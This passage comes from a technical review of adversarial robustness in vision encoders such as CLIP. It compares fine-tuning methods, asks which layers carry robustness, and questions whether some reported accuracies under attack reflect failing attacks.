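Tuning may also have made standard backbones look worse than they are. Hua and colleagues used a grid search, and the benchmark allowed separate learning rates for the backbone and the classifier, but both kept ε fixed. Ngnawé and colleagues varied ε on a schedule, but they reused learning rates from a 30-minute search on the fixed-ε version, so the scheduled models might have done better with their own search.

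A robust backbone therefore seems close to necessary when training is limited to few weights or few updates. With full fine-tuning and enough updates, it isn't essential but still helps, most of all when resistance at the full perturbation budget matters more than clean accuracy.

### Which data and which layers make CLIP robust?

Studies of CLIP usually adversarially fine-tune its image encoder on one dataset and test it zero-shot on others. TeCoA, the usual method from the previous section, uses class labels. Another method, FARE, trains the encoder without labels to keep an image's embedding from changing under attack.

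Fine-tuning data affects which datasets the model is robust on. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* compares a method that uses ImageNet labels with its own, which uses a million captioned web images. At 1/255 on ImageNet, the ImageNet-trained model scored 39.42% under attack and the web-trained model 31.15%. On ImageNet-R, which has the same kinds of object in a different visual style, the web-trained model scored slightly higher, 42.45% against 40.95%. Some of the robustness gained from training on ImageNet was evidently specific to that dataset. Both methods trained at 1/255, and neither reached 4% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

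The text used to generate the training attacks also matters. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses richer descriptions of each image and reports a better balance between clean and adversarial accuracy in zero-shot tests.

To see which layers adversarial fine-tuning changes, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, replaced the parts of a standard CLIP encoder one by one with those of a FARE model. On Caltech256 at 4/255, replacing only the embedding layer, which turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention module in the first block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little.

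The FARE model's embedding layer and first attention module both seem to discard information that an attacker could use. The embedding layer responds less to fine detail and more to broad shapes. The attention module gives almost the same output whatever the image. Its output for a plain white image had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its outputs for 500 random images, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP.

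Replacing the deeper layers with those of the FARE model mostly hurt performance on new data. On Flowers, accuracy on both clean and attacked images gradually fell as more layers were replaced. Nie and colleagues therefore froze CLIP, blurred its input slightly, and mixed a fixed pattern into the first attention module's output. They trained only that pattern, using 2,000 images, and report average accuracies over 16 datasets of 67.0% on clean images and 57.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

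However, there are good reasons to doubt the accuracies under attack. The attack barely affects their TeCoA model, which averages 49.6% on clean images and 48.2% at 4/255. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), a TeCoA model with the same training budget falls from 81.69% to 31.91% on STL10 and from 65.15% to 11.83% on CIFAR10, under the usually weaker PGD-10. That model was trained on smaller images, which may explain some of the difference.

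Another method, TGA, scores 50.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255 in Nie and colleagues' tests. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports 0.07% for TGA at only 1/255, again with somewhat different training.

Nie and colleagues' own results also suggest that the attacks were failing. One version of their defence keeps 48.4% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 39.2% under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. For several models, doubling ε from 2/255 to 4/255 makes no difference to accuracy under FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Blurring the input, with no other change, raises standard CLIP's accuracy under attack on Caltech256 from 0% to 57.5%. Perhaps the attack didn't account for the blur properly, but this is only a guess.

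That leaves the comparison of internal representations, which doesn't depend on any attack. The first block of the adversarially fine-tuned models did not resemble any layer of standard CLIP, by a similarity measure related to CCA. Adversarial fine-tuning evidently changes the early layers a great deal, but it is still uncertain how much of the robustness comes from them.

Adversarially fine-tuning CLIP may also not be the best way to get a robust encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* compares encoders inside models that answer questions about images. On one benchmark, under attack at 4/255, a model with a FARE encoder scored 40.9, while one with an encoder from large-scale adversarial pre-training scored 57.8. The second model also scored higher on clean images, 72.4 against 67.1. A model with a smaller adversarially trained encoder scored only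 38.6 under attack, but scale isn't the only difference between the smaller and larger robust models.
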